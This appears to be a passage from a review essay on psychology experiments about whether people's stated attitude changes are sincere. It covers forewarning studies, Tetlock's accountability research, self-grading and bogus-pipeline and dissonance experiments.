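Wood and Quinn also left out a condition from Hass (1975) in which people who knew only the topic shifted by 1.32. They had a good reason, since Hass had told everyone that the study was about what makes communication persuasive, and people could have guessed that the speaker would disagree with them. An earlier review by Johnson and Eagly covered five studies of people who expected to state their opinions to others whose positions they did not know. Those people did become more moderate. They may have done so because they expected to have to speak, which most people in the warning experiments did not.

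### Agreeing early to avoid feeling gullible

McGuire and Millman had suggested a motive that could operate in private. People who expect a very persuasive speech may worry that it will change their minds and leave them feeling gullible. They can avoid feeling gullible by moving toward the speaker's view beforehand. When the speech comes, they can tell themselves that they already held a similar view.

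Their participants read about issues such as how hard it would be to find a cure for cancer, and learned that an effective persuader would argue against them. Warned participants moved toward the expected view by 0.24, although the confidence interval just includes zero. After the message, they agreed with it exactly as much as people who had no warning. So the early agreement did not add to the effect of the message, although one might expect it to if the warned people had already begun to persuade themselves.

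Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, divides the motives for changing one's attitudes into concerns about oneself, about relations with other people and about understanding the issue. McGuire and Millman's theory involves the first motive, since people agree early to satisfy themselves. Like an attempt to impress someone, this early agreement serves a purpose other than finding the right answer.

If the theory is right, people should shift most when they most expect to lose the argument. The comparisons between studies mostly fit:

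- People warned of an expert shifted by an average of 0.71 in 12 studies, while those warned of a peer shifted by −0.04 in three.
- When the warning described the message as highly persuasive, the shift was 0.44, compared with 0.27 when its persuasiveness was unclear.
- Among the highly persuasive messages, the shift was 0.88 when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message convincing, and 0.34 when they had only the experimenter's word for it.

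The studies with experts also tended to describe the message as persuasive and to deal with factual questions, so these comparisons are not independent. They also leave open whether people simply defer to experts. The best evidence against simple deference comes from people who knew about the expert's message but did not expect to hear it. They showed no significant change in either Hass and Mann's experiments or those in Cooper and Jones's *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change* (1970). If knowing what an expert thinks were enough to persuade people, they should have changed too. Cooper and Jones concluded that their second experiment favoured the self-esteem explanation, and that a warning does not change people's beliefs when their self-esteem is not at stake.

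Shifts were larger on factual questions (0.78) than on matters of opinion (0.30), contrary to one of McGuire's more specific predictions. He argued that people should not need to agree early on factual questions, because changing their minds about facts only shows that they are open to evidence. The larger shifts may again be because the factual studies used experts and persuasive messages.

A bigger problem is that hardly any of the experimenters measured whether people felt gullible. Wood and Quinn acknowledged that they had to infer the motive from the pattern of shifts, but much of the same pattern would appear if people feared looking gullible to the researcher. McGuire and Millman recognised that early agreement might also make a good impression if others knew of it. This is a clear case of the confusion between motives that Leary and his colleagues described in *Distinguishing Intrapsychic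 From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*.

### What a return to the old view can show

Two people who expect a cure for cancer soon might both lower their ratings of its likelihood when they learn that an expert is about to argue the opposite. The first still expects a cure but doesn't want the experimenter to think her naive. The second tells herself that she was never very sure, and for the moment believes it. If the experimenter cancels the talk, both return to their original ratings, because the first no longer risks looking naive and the second no longer has to prepare to lose the argument.

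Their ratings are identical throughout, although only the first woman was pretending. Snap-back therefore shows that a shift depended on the expected event, but not that the person never believed what she said, because a belief can disappear when the reason for adopting it does. Wood and Quinn thought this happened in most of the experiments they reviewed. They suggested that people were probably unaware of it, because agreeing in advance would do little to protect their pride if they knew that was why they had agreed.

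They drew a narrower conclusion from snap-back that is easier to defend, which is that it counts against the idea that people were mainly responding to evidence. If people had changed their views because they wanted to be right and took the expert's opinion as evidence, the new views should have survived the cancellation. The cancellation did not make the expert any less of an expert, and mentioning the message again might even have reminded people of the evidence. But the new views disappeared.

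A shift that remains after the cancellation is just as hard to interpret, because people may stick to their earlier rating to avoid looking inconsistent to the experimenter. This is most likely in experiments that question the same people twice, and is probably less of a problem for Hass and Mann's results. Their first experiment had 14 people in the group waiting for the message and 28 in the cancelled comparison, so at least 14 of those 28 cannot have been in the waiting group. If they had given no earlier rating, they had nothing to stay consistent with, yet about half of the shift remained.

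The half of the attitude change that remained was not necessarily a settled belief. Some people may have doubted the cancellation, especially if they suspected that the experimenter was testing their reaction to it. Others may have needed more than a few minutes to abandon an attitude that no longer had a use. The people whose attitudes stayed changed were probably not responding only to hearing of the expert's opinion, because those who knew of the message but never expected to hear it did not change significantly.

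The instructions can also cause attitudes to return to their original position. An experimenter who announces that the discussion is off and immediately hands out the same questionnaire gives people a fairly strong hint that they may now answer differently. Having a different researcher collect the second rating, as part of an apparently unrelated survey, would weaken the hint and reduce the pressure to look consistent.

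The most helpful experiment would vary both the privacy of the answers and the cancellation. If people are managing the impression they make on a discussion partner, those who expect a discussion should shift and then return, while those who expect to answer privately should hardly shift. McGuire and Millman's explanation predicts a shift and a return in both groups, provided that people expect the opponent to be persuasive. Cialdini's 1973 experiment included private and public answers as well as a cancellation, but Wood and Quinn give one figure for everyone after the cancellation, so we can't tell from it whether the people who had expected a discussion, and who had more reason to adjust their answers, were also the ones who returned.

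### Expecting a message and expecting to justify oneself

In 16 of the 20 studies, people expected to hear or read someone else's arguments and then fill in a questionnaire. They did not have to defend their views, so they were not accountable for them. Wood and Quinn excluded studies in which people expected to state their position to an audience with unknown views.

A person who expects to listen worries about being persuaded, while a person who expects to speak has to work out what to say. The speaker can't just adopt the other person's conclusion, because the other person may ask for reasons. Chaiken (1980) found that people who expected to discuss a topic were influenced by the number of arguments in a message and not by how likable its author was. Preparing to discuss an issue seems to make people look for things to say about it.

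Thinking also seems to have a different effect in warning studies than in accountability experiments. In four warning studies, people wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings, and on average they did not shift (−0.02). In two studies, one of them among those four, the experimenters kept some people busy with another task after the warning, and those people shifted by 0.60. Wood and Quinn concluded that early agreement involves little thought about the issue, and that thinking tends to produce resistance. In Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 accountability experiment, however, people shifted toward their partner only if they had written down their thoughts first.

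The contrast is less clear within a single warning study. Mays (1975) warned people of a persuasive expert and found a shift of 0.61 when they waited, 0.96 when something distracted them and 1.17 when they listed their thoughts. The waiting and thought-listing groups had only 16 people each, so the order of these results could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that thinking made people resist. Of the other three studies with thought-listing, two showed almost no shift and one showed a shift away from the appeal. All three used peers rather than an expert, and peers produce little agreement anyway.

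The two situations also differ once the message arrives. In 17 studies that delivered the message, people who had been warned were less persuaded than people who had not, with an average difference of −0.38. A warning can therefore make a person agree in advance and also help them resist later. A listener can do both because nobody has asked them to defend one position consistently, whereas someone who has told a discussion partner where they stand will find it harder to change sides when the discussion begins.

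For these reasons, the averages of 0.37 and 0.08 are a poor guide to what accountable people do when they no longer expect an audience. The most relevant figure is the shift of 0.87 among people who expected to discuss an unimportant topic with an opponent. It is similar to the shifts of roughly 0.6 and 0.8 in the 1989 experiment. However, it comes from only two studies, and the meta-analysis does not separately report how much of that shift remained after the discussion was cancelled.

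## Experiments that examine thinking before the answer is given

Experiments that cancel the audience can show what happens to a shift in people's stated views once they no longer need it, but not how the shift came about. To study that, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people who expected to justify their views to write down their thoughts in confidence. They also varied when people learned that they would have to justify their views. If an audience changes only what people say, their confidential thoughts should resemble those of people who don't expect an audience. It also shouldn't matter when they learn about the audience, as long as they know before they answer.

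### The social contingency model

Tetlock based his predictions on a theory he called the social contingency model. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 chapter in which he developed these ideas, explains that he pictured the decision-maker as a politician who wants to keep the approval and respect of the people he or she answers to. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can. How they cope with an audience therefore depends on whether they already have an easy and acceptable answer.

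When people know their audience's view, they can move toward it without weighing any arguments. Tetlock called this rule of thumb the acceptability heuristic.

A student who knows nothing about the partner has no such shortcut. The partner might object to any position, so the student tries to anticipate objections and find a position that can withstand them. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

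People who have already committed to a position spend most of their effort finding reasons for it, which is called defensive bolstering. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers had to answer for a failing policy. Those who had little job security and faced a sceptical board of directors were the most likely to put more resources into the policy.

People can also combine these strategies. Someone who has to face a stranger may guess at the stranger's views and shift toward them, while also thinking through objections. Because people may privately adopt part of a known audience's view, the model does not specify whether a given shift is sincere. It more clearly predicts that an audience will make people think harder when they do not know its views and have not yet taken a position.

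According to Psych Safety, Tetlock's 1983 study, *Accountability and complexity of thought*, found that people who had to answer to someone with known liberal or conservative views shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who did not know the views of the person they had to answer to kept their positions, thought in more complex ways, and seemed to anticipate what a critic might say.

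### The experiment with four audiences

The 1989 experiment repeated this comparison and also varied the order of the questions. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups, combining four audiences (nobody, a stranger, a liberal or a conservative) with two orders (thoughts before or after ratings). Everyone learned about the audience before reporting either thoughts or ratings.

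In the instructions, the experimenters promised participants that nobody could trace their written thoughts to them, and asked for complete candour. The ratings, however, were for the discussion partner to see. The researchers thus had a supposedly private text and a public answer from each participant on the same issue.

Two scorers then rated the thoughts for integrative complexity, regardless of which side of the issue each person took. One participant scored 5 by comparing how victims and criminals see capital punishment, and then supporting it only for especially vicious crimes when guilt is beyond doubt. Nobody scored 7. The scorers agreed closely (correlation 0.87), and where they differed, the researchers used the score from the one who knew neither the hypotheses nor which group each participant was in.

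The table gives the averages across the four issues. Higher ratings are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thoughts written first** | | | | |
| None | 1.56 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 4.37 |
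| **Ratings given first** | | | | |
| None | 1.64 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 1.39 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.32 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.47 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience scored 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those facing no audience. The effect was large (d of about 0.9, by a rough calculation from the published test statistic), but the difference was modest in absolute terms. A score of 2 lies between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two, so people facing an unknown audience had begun to acknowledge another side, but few can have been weighing the two against each other.

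People facing a stranger gave ratings only slightly closer to the middle of the scale (4.68) than people with no audience did (4.80). Tetlock and colleagues had considered that people in this position might retreat to the midpoint, which takes little thought, to avoid a sharp disagreement. If they had mainly done that, the change should have appeared in their ratings, which the partner was going to see. It appeared instead in their thoughts, which were not going to be shown to the partner.

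Among people who gave their ratings first, an audience instead reduced complexity, from 1.64 with no audience to between 1.32 and 1.47 with one. Unaccountable people's thoughts were about equally complex in either order, so Tetlock and colleagues did not find the simplification they had expected from dissonance alone. But unaccountable people listed more liberal thoughts after rating the issues than before (2.26 against 1.75). Most participants leaned liberal, so this looks like some private bolstering that the complexity scores did not measure.

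The drop in complexity fits both rival explanations of attitude change. People who expect a conversation may notice more inconsistencies in their thinking and resolve them for their own comfort, or they may be rehearsing a defence. Tetlock and colleagues regarded these explanations as complementary, consistent with Tetlock and Manstead's 1985 argument.

Personality measures gave a further hint about motives. The researchers expected socially anxious people to shift more toward a known audience, because they should care more about disapproval. They did not, and the correlations were below 0.10. Social anxiety was instead related to how people thought. Anxious people who had already rated the issues and expected to meet a conservative wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than others did. Tetlock and colleagues also write that anxious people thought in more complex ways when they faced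 an unknown audience, but the correlation they print is negative, which would mean the opposite, so either the description or the sign must be wrong.

### How much of the shift went through the thoughts

People shifted their ratings toward the views of a known audience only when they wrote before rating, which Tetlock and colleagues had not expected. In those groups, the average ratings of people expecting a liberal and people expecting a conservative differed by 1.12 points. Among people who rated first, the difference was 0.04 points.

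This counts against the acceptability heuristic, which should need no preparation. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the shifts in this experiment occurred because people tried to understand how their partner saw the issues. The thoughts people listed fit that explanation. Those expecting a liberal partner listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than those expecting no partner, and those expecting a conservative did the reverse.

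Tetlock and colleagues then adjusted the ratings statistically for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, in effect comparing people who had the same mix of thoughts but expected different partners. The shift in ratings became considerably smaller but remained statistically reliable, which suggests that the audience affected ratings partly by changing people's thoughts and partly in some other way.

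A rough calculation suggests how much of the shift in ratings thoughts might explain. People with no audience listed 0.97 more liberal than conservative thoughts, and their average rating was 0.80 above the midpoint. If someone with equal numbers of both would rate an issue at the midpoint, and each extra liberal thought raises the rating by the same amount, that amount is about 0.8 points. People expecting a liberal audience listed 1.51 more liberal than conservative thoughts. This increase of 0.54 should raise their rating by about 0.45 points, or about two thirds of the actual shift of 0.69. For the conservative audience, thoughts would account for about 0.34 of the 0.43 points, or roughly four fifths. The assumptions are crude, and the true shares could easily be different.

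Dividing the opinion shift into a part explained by people's thoughts and an unexplained part does not cleanly separate belief from impression management. The unexplained part may well include some adjustment of stated opinions to suit the partner, but it may also reflect thinking that a count of thoughts misses. A student may write down the same two arguments as before and find the conservative one more convincing this time. The student's opinion would then change without any change in the count, so even a completely sincere shift could leave an unexplained part.

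The part explained by people's thoughts is just as uncertain, because people may have chosen those thoughts to suit the answer. A student who has already decided to sound conservative has good reason to spend the next five minutes collecting conservative arguments. That decision then causes both the thoughts and the rating, which produces the same statistical pattern as being persuaded by the arguments.

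For the same reason, thoughts that people write before an expected discussion are only partly private. The partner will not read them, so the writer has no need to falsify them. But the writer is about to have a taped conversation on the same subject and is likely to use the time to prepare for it. The written thoughts may be an honest record of that preparation but not of the writer's own opinion.

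Some participants may also have doubted the promise of confidentiality if they realized that the researchers could match the coded thoughts to the signed ratings.

### Why writing down thoughts had different effects

Listing thoughts was associated with a shift in the 1989 experiment but not in the warning studies that Wood and Quinn combined. One plausible reason is that the two situations call for different thoughts. Given the same five minutes, a student who has to explain his or her views to a conservative will probably list conservative arguments, because it helps to know how the partner thinks, while a student who is about to hear an attack on those views will probably prepare rebuttals. Researchers could check this by counting the arguments on each side in both kinds of experiment.

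The 1989 comparison also doesn't cleanly separate thinking from not thinking, because the people who gave their ratings first could still consider their partner's views as they read the instructions. They lacked only the five minutes and the request to write. The comparison also comes from a single experiment, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A better experiment would ask some people to prepare for a discussion and others to prepare for a speech by the same opponent, and have half of each group list their thoughts.

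### Telling people before or after they see the evidence

In his other method, Tetlock varied when he told people that they would have to justify their judgments of some evidence. He told some people before they saw the evidence and others after they saw it but before they answered. This method does not rely on people's reports of their thoughts.

In an experiment published in 1983, people read about a murder case and judged it. Readers of such cases usually give too much weight to the evidence they read first. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict didn't show this bias, and they remembered the evidence better. Those who learned that they would have to justify it only after reading the case still showed the bias.

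In a 1985 experiment, participants read essays that argued for one side of an issue. People tend to assume that a writer believes what the essay argues, even when they know that someone else assigned the position. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer paid more attention to the pressure the writer was under, but those who learned this after reading did not.

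*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports the most informative of the three experiments. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test and predicted how the same people had answered another 16. Some participants knew before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their predictions. They formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence in their predictions than participants who answered anonymously or who learned they would have to justify their predictions only after seeing the first set.

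These results are hard to explain as people merely adjusting their answers to suit an audience. Everyone who had an audience knew about it by the time they answered, so they all had the same reason and opportunity to adjust. If accountability worked only at that point, it should have made no difference whether people were told early or late. The effect must have arisen while they were taking in the evidence.

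The gain in accuracy strengthens the argument because participants can make a prediction sound more cautious or agreeable, but they cannot deliberately move it toward a correct answer they do not know.

People who learned early that they would be held accountable became more accurate than people with no audience. People in the late group may have been defending an opinion they had already formed, which might have hidden any shading in their answers, but this does not explain the early group's accuracy. The early group presumably did want to impress someone, or at least to avoid embarrassment, and they seem to have pursued that aim by thinking more carefully. A wish to make a good impression and a real change in thinking can therefore go together.

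### Caution and the use of irrelevant facts

Another way to explain Tetlock's results is that accountability makes people cautious. Someone who will have to defend a prediction may avoid extreme answers, and in tasks where people usually jump to conclusions, this would look like better judgment. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, designed an experiment in which caution would produce different results from changed thinking.

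In one experiment, 160 students predicted the grades of a student named Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 31 or 3. Others also learned facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how often he played tennis and the longest time he had dated one person. A third group learned his study hours and additional relevant facts, such as that he found most of his courses extremely interesting. The same students also judged a psychotherapy patient in a similar way. Previous experimenters had found that useless facts make people's predictions less extreme, although they should make no difference. This is called the dilution effect.

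Accountable participants moderated their predictions more than others did when they had useless facts, but they also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts. They seemed to be using more of whatever information they had. If accountability simply made people cautious, their predictions should have moved toward the middle whatever facts they received. With only ten people in each condition, the size of these effects is uncertain.

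The experiment also shows that a real change in thinking is not necessarily an improvement. The accountable students took more into account but did not get better at telling which facts mattered.

### Audiences whose views people know

None of these experiments shows whether people who conform to a known audience are sincere. In the experiments on timing and bias, participants did not know their audience's views, so they had no opinion to move toward. They also judged matters such as a murder case or a stranger's personality, about which they had no earlier opinion to abandon. People might read evidence more carefully for an audience whose views they don't know and still express conservative views they don't hold to a conservative audience.

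Researchers could adapt the timing test to known audiences by giving people a balanced set of arguments about capital punishment and revealing the partner's politics to some before they read and to others afterwards. Equal shifts in both groups would suggest that people adjust their answers at the end. A larger shift among those who knew beforehand would suggest that the partner affected how they read the arguments. The 1989 experiment could not test this, because everyone learned about the partner at the same time and nobody received arguments.

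Another approach is to vary people's goals. In *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along*, Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996) led people to expect a discussion with a partner whose opinion they knew, and compared those who wanted to be accurate with those who wanted to make a good impression. The comparison is useful because both groups face the same audience and have the same information about it. If people conform mainly because they treat the partner's opinion as evidence, those who want to be accurate should conform too.

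In an experiment with a business decision, researchers first got people thinking about one of two goals, accuracy or getting along with others, and then told them that a group member favoured a solution that was in fact poor. Only some people expected to explain their decision to this person. Those who had accuracy in mind and expected to explain themselves made better decisions and did not conform, while everyone else conformed.

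Accountability thus made people more independent when they cared about being right, even though they knew what would please their colleague. People conformed when they did not have to explain anything, so fear of an awkward conversation cannot be the whole reason for their conformity. They may have taken the colleague's preference as a hint about the right answer, or been too uninterested to look for a better one.

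### Whether accountability changes thinking or only what people report

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked whether accountability alters how people think or merely what they say they think. They approached the question by distinguishing between the ground rules under which people have to answer to someone, and they recommended treating thought as an internalised dialogue. On this view, a person who thinks about an issue is already arguing with an imagined opponent, and an audience can change the thinking by changing who that opponent is. Private thought and preparation for an audience are therefore less distinct than the question implies.

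Tetlock argues that accountability can change either what people say or how they think. In the examples Tetlock and Mellers give, people change what they say when they shift their public attitudes, and change how they think when they become more self-critical or self-justifying. The timing experiments support the claim about thinking quite well. The evidence for the claim about what people say is weaker, because the attitude shifts in the 1989 experiment seemed to depend on thinking too.

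Accountability does not always affect thinking, even when people know about it beforehand. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* describes two experiments in which people had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. The researchers expected this to make people rely less on their memory of similar cases and more on rules. That would have lowered accuracy in the first experiment, where relying on memory worked better, and raised it in the second, where using rules worked better. Neither accuracy nor strategy changed, but people were less confident on the trials that required a justification. Since their judgments were no different, they may have felt real doubt or just reported the same belief more modestly.

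### Grading one's own work

People usually rate themselves favourably, but an audience can make them more modest. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues investigated why. Students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded their own work. Before grading, some learned that they would have to defend their grades to an award-winning graduate student in logic and English composition. These students gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.82 for students who expected no discussion.

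A second experiment found a larger difference on an eleven-point scale, where accountable students rated themselves 7.71 on average and the others 9.43. Becker was going to read every student's essay, and half of the students were told that Becker was only a high school student. Accountable students rated themselves lower whether or not they were told this. By a rough calculation, d was about 0.5 in the first experiment and over 2 in the second, so the effect is real but its size is very uncertain.

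The third experiment bears most directly on impression management. One group of students had to justify the grades they gave themselves to Becker under their own names, and another had to do so in writing but anonymously. The named students gave themselves 7.21, the anonymous ones 7.94, and students who did not have to justify anything 8.27. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically reliable. Preparing a justification apparently had little effect unless Becker would know whose it was, as one would expect if students were mainly trying not to look conceited.

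However, many of the anonymous students had not taken in the instructions. When the researchers checked, 21 of the 49 thought they would not have to justify their grades, compared with 5 of the 45 named students. The anonymous group may have kept their grades high partly because nearly half of them did not feel accountable.

In the fourth experiment, students who had to answer to a Becker reputed to be very judgmental gave themselves grades of 6.37, and those who had to answer to a relaxed, uncritical Becker gave themselves 7.78. Students who expected the judgmental Becker to read their essay, but did not have to defend it, gave themselves 8.08. Accountable students also reported thinking somewhat more about their weaknesses as writers (4.43 against 3.82 on a seven-point scale), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because students answered this question after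 grading themselves, the difference is not clear evidence that accountability changed their thinking. Those who had just given themselves a low mark may have been thinking about their weaknesses because of it.

The students also learned about Becker only after writing the essay. In Tetlock's timing experiments, people who learned this late that they were accountable showed no change, which might suggest that these students were only adjusting the grade. But the students could presumably reread the essay with Becker in mind before grading it, and the people in Tetlock's late groups may not have had a similar chance.

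Sedikides and colleagues acknowledged that their measure cannot separate concern about others' opinions from private concerns. They suggested asking whether accountability still has an effect in strictly private conditions, and whether the lower grades last for a week or a month.

### Managers who gave a private judgment first

Most of these experiments compare people who have an audience with different people who do not, so the researchers never learn what any one accountable person thought beforehand. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff at several advertising agencies privately judge 12 advertisements, then see research data about them, and then predict how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions. Brown could then estimate how much each person's predictions relied on the earlier private judgment and how much on the research.

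Accountable members of the research and account departments gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable members of the creative department gave it less weight than theirs did. Brown attributes the difference to the groups' supervisors, who tend to favour numbers in research and account departments and intuition in creative departments. This looks like conformity to a known audience's way of reaching a decision rather than to a particular conclusion.

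Unlike Tetlock and Boettger's students, accountable managers relied more heavily on their own judgment when the research was of little use for predicting what consumers would like. Experience may have helped them to recognise data they could ignore. But accountability raised their confidence whether or not their predictions were right, whereas it had made Tetlock and Kim's participants more realistic about their own accuracy.

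Brown collected the private judgments before anyone mentioned accountability, so they can serve as a baseline that no audience had influenced. They do not show whether the managers later changed their minds. An accountable creative who ignored the research might have become convinced that it was worthless, or might only have avoided agreeing with it in front of colleagues. Asking everyone to judge the advertisements privately again after the predictions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

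## Lie-detector procedures and measures of bodily arousal

Promising confidentiality or cancelling a discussion makes it easier for people to be frank, but they can still choose not to be. Some psychologists have therefore tried to make lying seem pointless by persuading people that a machine can read their attitudes. Others have recorded bodily arousal to find out whether people feel uneasy after arguing for something they don't believe. Both methods became important in the dispute over why people's stated attitudes change after they argue against their own view in induced-compliance experiments.

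### Making the machine believable

In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) assumed that nobody wants a machine to contradict them about their own feelings. The experimenter asks participants to predict the reading of a machine that actually measures nothing, and uses the prediction as the measure of their attitude.

Harold Sigall and Richard Page used a version that worked like this:

1. A participant fills in a short questionnaire about harmless matters such as films and music. An accomplice secretly copies her answers.
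2. In another room, she holds a steering wheel that moves a pointer along a scale from −3 to 3. The experimenter attaches electrodes to her forearms and explains that the machine picks up her first impulse to turn the wheel, before she can distort it.
3. The experimenter locks the wheel and reads out the questionnaire items. Lights flash, and a needle swings to the answer she gave earlier. The accomplice is moving it from the next room.
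4. On one item, the experimenter invites her to try to fool the machine. The needle still goes to her original answer.
5. The experimenter covers the meter and asks her to predict its reading on the questions that matter. She expects to see afterwards how well she did.

A participant who wants to distort her answers now expects the experimenter to detect it within minutes. The procedure seems to have convinced people. When Joel Cooper used a different machine, a few participants thought the first reading was slightly off, so he pretended to adjust the machine, and the second reading satisfied them. Most participants were surprised to learn afterwards that the machine was fake.

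### How answers change

In one of Sigall and Page's experiments, women waited with a man who answered a telephone and was gratuitously rude to the caller. On average, women who rated him in the ordinary way said they liked him, while those who predicted the machine's reading said they did not. For some of the women he wore leg braces, because Sigall and Page expected people to be especially reluctant to criticise a disabled man. The gap between the two groups' answers was larger when he wore the braces, but not reliably.

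In another experiment, 60 white male students judged how well each of 22 traits described either Americans or Black people. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average for "honest" as a description of Black people was 0.67 in ordinary ratings and −0.33 in predictions of the machine's reading. For "lazy" it was −0.73 in ordinary ratings and 0.60 in predictions. The average for "honest" as a description of Americans rose from −0.27 to 0.60, so the machine did not make all judgments more negative.

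Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that answers given with and without the machine differed reliably on average, in the direction expected if people gave fewer socially desirable answers with it. The difference was larger when people had to guess the machine's output. The procedure therefore changes what people report, but comparing the two sets of answers cannot show which is closer to what people believe.

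Jones and Sigall were cautious on this point and offered three explanations. The simplest is that people stop telling polite lies. Another is that people are often unsure what they think and would rather err on the harsh side, because claiming to be tolerant and then being exposed as a bigot is more embarrassing than the reverse. This second explanation does not easily account for the more favourable ratings of Americans.

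Their last explanation is that the machine directs people's attention to their gut feelings. A student may believe that Black people are as honest as anyone else, but also suspect that his body reacts in a prejudiced way, because he has heard that most people's do. He could then give different answers to the two questions without lying. This would also explain why the effect is larger when people have to guess the machine's output, since they may then think about what their bodies might reveal.

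Whichever explanation is right, the procedure should have little effect on self-deception, because a participant can base her prediction only on what she thinks she feels. If she knows she is exaggerating, she has good reason to stop, but if she has talked herself into a new opinion, she will expect the machine to confirm it. In principle, then, the bogus pipeline should remove faked attitude change and leave sincere change intact.

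The gut-feeling explanation makes this less clear-cut. Someone who sincerely changed her mind ten minutes ago may assume that the machine detects an older, deeper feeling, and so predict that it will show her original view. Her answers would then leave out the new view even though she held it.

### Why researchers turned to induced compliance

The lie detector seemed well suited to experiments on induced compliance, because dissonance theory and impression management theory predicted the same attitude ratings when it was not used. In dissonance theory the change in ratings is sincere, while in the impression management theory of Tedeschi, Schlenker and Bonoma (1971) it is a pretence. A procedure that only discouraged lying would distinguish between the two theories.

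These experiments concern public commitment, which overlaps with accountability but differs from it. A participant writes or says something that other people will see and then reports an attitude, usually without having been told that she will have to explain or defend it. Her reputation may be at stake in both situations, but an accountable person is preparing for a future conversation, while a participant in an induced-compliance experiment is dealing with something she has already done. The results therefore apply best to people who have taken a public position and less well to those who are still deciding what to say.

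### The case that people were pretending

Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi (1978) measured attitudes with the bogus pipeline in two induced-compliance studies, and the usual attitude change disappeared. They concluded that people in ordinary experiments manage impressions, and that they stop when they believe the experimenter can detect their real attitudes.

Schlenker and colleagues proposed in 1980 that people change their stated attitudes to justify what they have done. This suggests why they would stop once attached to a lie detector. For example, someone who believes marijuana is harmful but persuades others to smoke it can say that it isn't very harmful. That justification won't work if the machine can reveal their original opinion, and offering it would mean lying a second time.

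But Schlenker and his co-authors defined self-presentation broadly. It could be unconscious or habitual, and the audience could be imaginary. People who believe a machine can detect their lies have a reason to stop pretending deliberately, but they may not stop doing something out of habit. Their theory could therefore have accommodated attitude change under the bogus pipeline, but such a result would have contradicted the claim that people knowingly fake the change. Gaes and his colleagues made the riskier prediction, that attitudes would not change under the bogus pipeline, and their results supported it.

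When only some people are attached to a machine, the electrodes may affect them in other ways. In another experiment, everyone answered through the machine, but some people thought it was reliable and others thought it was not. Only those who thought it unreliable showed attitude change. If electrodes alone prevented attitude change, neither group should have shown any. This is probably the best evidence for the view that people were pretending to have changed their attitudes.

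### Blaming the discomfort on something else

Defenders of dissonance theory suggested instead that attitude change was missing because people might well have blamed their discomfort on the unfamiliar machine they were wired to. If discomfort drives people to change their attitudes, they should have no reason to change them when they think it comes from something else. Zanna and Cooper had found in 1974 that people who took a pill they believed to be arousing did not change their attitudes after arguing against them. Gonzalez and Cooper later reduced attitude change by remarking that the new fluorescent lighting made some people tense.

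In *Dissonance Arousal*, Croyle and Cooper (1983) reported two experiments with Princeton students, one without a recording machine and one with it. All the students were men who had said in a survey one to three weeks earlier that they opposed banning alcohol on campus. In the first experiment, 30 of them listed arguments about the ban for a campus committee. One group argued for the ban after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group was told to argue for it, and a third freely argued against it.

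The experimenter then asked participants for their attitudes again. Those who had freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points toward it on a 31-point scale, from clear opposition (23.1) to roughly the middle (about 15.9). The other groups moved about 2.5 points toward whichever position they had argued.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 30 new students, one of whom dropped out because of illness. The students wore electrodes on their fingers and wrists and believed the research was about how mental tasks affect the body. In the three minutes after the students finished writing, Croyle and Cooper counted brief rises in skin conductance, which become more frequent under emotional stress. The figures in the last column are adjusted for how often these rises occurred in each student before the task.

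| Task | Attitude change without recording (first experiment) | Skin responses in three minutes (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Freely argued for the ban | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Argued for the ban on instruction | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Freely argued against the ban | 2.4 | 4.6 |

The students who had freely argued against their own view were thus more aroused than the others, although their heart rates were no higher. But hardly anyone's attitude changed in this experiment. The average change across all three groups was 0.2 points, and the groups did not differ reliably.

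Croyle and Cooper suggested that the students had felt the discomfort but blamed it on the recording equipment. The experimenter had never described the equipment as a lie detector, so fear of exposure seemed an unlikely reason that their attitudes had not changed. If people could blame their discomfort on harmless recording equipment, they might have done the same in the experiments by Gaes and his colleagues. Stults, Messé and Kerr argued in 1984 that the bogus pipeline gave people something else to blame for their arousal. If so, people who have stopped finding the machine unsettling should change their attitudes even if they still believe that it can detect what they really think. If the attitude change is only a pretence, they should keep reporting their original views.

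### How well the arousal evidence holds up

The second experiment doesn't rule out fear of exposure. The students were still connected to the recorder when they answered the attitude question, and the experimenter did not switch it off until three minutes later. The experimenter never mentioned lie detection, but some students may have thought of it anyway. Most people already associated such equipment with lie detection, a fact Jones and Sigall had relied on.

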